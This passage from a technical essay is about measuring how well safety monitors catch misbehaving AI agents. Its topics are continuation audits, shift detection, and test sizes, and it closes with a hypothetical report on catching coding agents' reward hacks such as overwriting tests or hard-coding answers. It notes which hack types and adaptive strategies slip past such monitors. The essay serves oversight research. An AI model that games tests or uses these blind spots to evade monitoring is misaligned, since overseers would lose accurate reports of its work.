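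The best result comes from building audits on real sessions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took sessions between people and a coding agent, cut them partway through and had an auditor continue them. These audits had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits invented from scratch. A third of the comparison transcripts contained real misbehavior, so the judge couldn't simply pick whichever transcript had misbehavior in it.

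The evidence is limited because the comparison used only ten original sessions. The same small model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote and judged the continuations, and a stronger judge might detect more. Part of each audit was real, so the judge had less to detect. For monitor tests, the method could provide real beginnings for attacks, though the attacks themselves would still be artificial.

### What a win rate proves about distance

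A win rate puts a lower limit on the total variation distance between audits and real transcripts. If the distance is d, even a perfect judge can be right about at most 1 − (1 − d)²/2 of pairs. A judge fooled at a rate w is right about 1 − w of them, so

d ≥ 1 − √(2w)

A win rate of 4.6% means the distance is at least 0.70, and a win rate of 32.8% means it is at least 0.19. Both lower bounds are rough because the real transcripts were 25 Claude Code sessions from one researcher.

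As with the classifier test, the limit works in only one direction, since a judge that can't tell the two apart may just be weak. Kissane and colleagues also compared audits with ordinary coding sessions, whereas the error in a recall estimate is limited by the distance between test attacks and real attacks. Even a perfect win rate against real attacks wouldn't show that a test set covers attacks nobody has thought of. If every transcript in the set were a convincing example of an agent overwriting tests, recall on the set still wouldn't predict recall on an unfamiliar hack.

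### Watching for change after deployment

A test set that was representative in June may not be in December. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied a way to notice such changes without labels. It compares a monitor's latest scores, usually 100 or 200 of them, with a fixed set of earlier ones. For any score s, let F(s) be the share of scores at or below s. The method calculates the largest difference between the two sets,

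D = max |F_recent(s) − F_earlier(s)|

and raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold. If 90% of earlier scores were at or below 0.2 but only 60% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. Leong set the threshold by running the method on streams of harmless prompts where nothing changed.

He tested it 800 times, using four safety classifiers and five kinds of change. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 new ones, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of the runs, the alarm went off only after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. All the failures were false alarms, since every stream with a change eventually set off the alarm.

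That is a much easier problem than real use, where harmful prompts don't suddenly replace all the others. In a simulation where only some prompts were new, the new ones had to make up about 20% of the traffic before the method detected the change 80% of the time. The method can't notice rare attacks because one prompt in a window of 100 can change D by at most 0.01, while Leong's thresholds for one classifier were 0.19 and 0.29 in two setups.

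The method did worst on the attacks that matter most for recall. Leong added 22 attacks that had fooled one of the classifiers to that classifier's stream, and the method missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The attacks had fooled the classifier by scoring low, so most of them looked like harmless traffic by score alone. A different classifier gave most of the same attacks high scores, but the method still raised an alarm in only 14 of 40 runs there.

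Harmless changes can also trigger an alarm. When Leong used a more varied mixture of harmless prompts, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after he recalibrated the threshold on that mixture. An alarm is a good reason to collect new attacks and retest the monitor, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that recall hasn't dropped.

### How many attacks a claim needs

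Even with a representative source of attacks, a test can be too small for the claim a developer wants to make. Kaur's July 2026 paper works out how much a test without any failures can prove. It compares two possibilities, that the true failure rate is p or that it is half of p. A clean result is more likely at the lower rate, and after n independent tests it shifts the odds toward that rate by a factor of

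[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

The main theorem shows that a test of feasible size can provide strong evidence if the failure rate p is above a certain boundary, but no fixed test of feasible size can if p is below it, however varied the attacks are. For a developer who can run 100,000 tests and wants to double the odds, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000.

For a monitor, each test is an attack and each failure is a missed attack. The table gives how many independent attacks the monitor must catch with no misses.

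| What a clean result would show | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold toward half that miss rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A monitor with that miss rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

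To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor's recall is above 99%, a developer needs to test it on 299 attacks without a miss. For recall above 99.9%, the developer needs 2,995. The claim covers only attacks from the same source as the test set, and more attacks are needed if some are near-copies of others. Many monitors in published tests miss far more than 1% of attacks, so an ordinary confidence interval on recall is usually enough.

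Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one test, however many attempts it includes, because each attempt depends on the ones before. But one campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed tests. Suppose a red team beats weak monitors 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If it fails to beat a monitor, the odds that the monitor is strong rise ninefold. If the team instead beat strong monitors 85% of the time, a failure would raise those odds by only half. A developer can estimate the team's success rate against weak monitors by having it attack a monitor known to be weak. Kaur says almost no laboratory reports the result of such a check.

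### A worked report

In a hypothetical example, a monitor checks coding agents' transcripts for reward hacks. Its developer froze the monitor on March 1, including a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless transcripts. The monitor flagged 50 of 5,000 new harmless transcripts from ordinary traffic, a false positive rate of 1.0% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 1.3%).

The developer made three sets of attacks and commissioned a fourth from an outside team after the freeze. The natural hacks come from a later training run, one from each of 40 tasks, and nobody used them to build the monitor.

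| Source | Overwrites the tests | Hard-codes the answers | Solves an easier problem | All hacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 234 of 240 | 92 of 100 | 42 of 60 | 368 of 400 (92%) |
| Hacks inserted into honest runs | 115 of 120 | 74 of 90 | 45 of 90 | 234 of 300 (78%) |
| Model fine-tuned to hack | 77 of 80 | 53 of 70 | 20 of 50 | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Outside team | 19 of 20 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 60 | 78 of 120 (65%) |
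| Natural hacks | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 20 | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The 400 prompted attacks come from 40 templates, with ten attacks each. Results from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, so the 400 attacks provide about as much information as 108 independent ones. The next table shows the same correction for the other groups. An interval calculated from the effective sample size is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the groups instead. Another option is to resample whole tasks rather than individual hacks, as *It's Just a Small Weapon* does.

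In the adaptive test in the last row, ten outsiders with access to the monitor's documentation each spent 40 hours trying to get past it. The developer then made 50 new attempts with the most successful strategy, and the monitor caught 4.

| Source | Effective sample size | Recall (95% interval) | What the developer can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 108 | 92% (85% to 96%) | "It catches most attacks of the kind our prompts produce." |
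| Inserted hacks | 150 | 78% (71% to 84%) | "It misses roughly a fifth of the hacks we insert." |
| Fine-tuned model | 125 | 75% (67% to 82%) | "It misses about a quarter of this model's hacks." |
| Outside team | 60 | 65% (52% to 76%) | "It catches more than half of this team's attacks, which we hadn't seen." |
| Natural hacks | 40 | 60% (45% to 74%) | "In this training run, it caught somewhere between half and three quarters of the hacks we know about." |
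| Best adaptive strategy | 50 | 8% (3% to 19%) | "A skilled person with 40 hours and our documentation can get past it most of the time." |

Combined recall on the developer's own three sets is 84%, but that figure depends on how many attacks came from each source, so it shouldn't be the main result reported. Part of the gap between 84% and the 60% recall on natural hacks comes from the mix of hack types. Half of the natural hacks solve an easier problem, compared with 22% of the developer's own. Reweighting the developer's attacks to match the natural mix lowers recall on them to 72%. The remaining 12-point gap could be because natural hacks of the same type are harder to catch, or it could be chance, since 72% is inside the interval for the natural hacks.

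All these figures are for the March 1 version and for transcripts that the monitor reads. To say how many hacks would lead to a response, the developer would also have to publish the coverage and human review figures that GovAI recommends.
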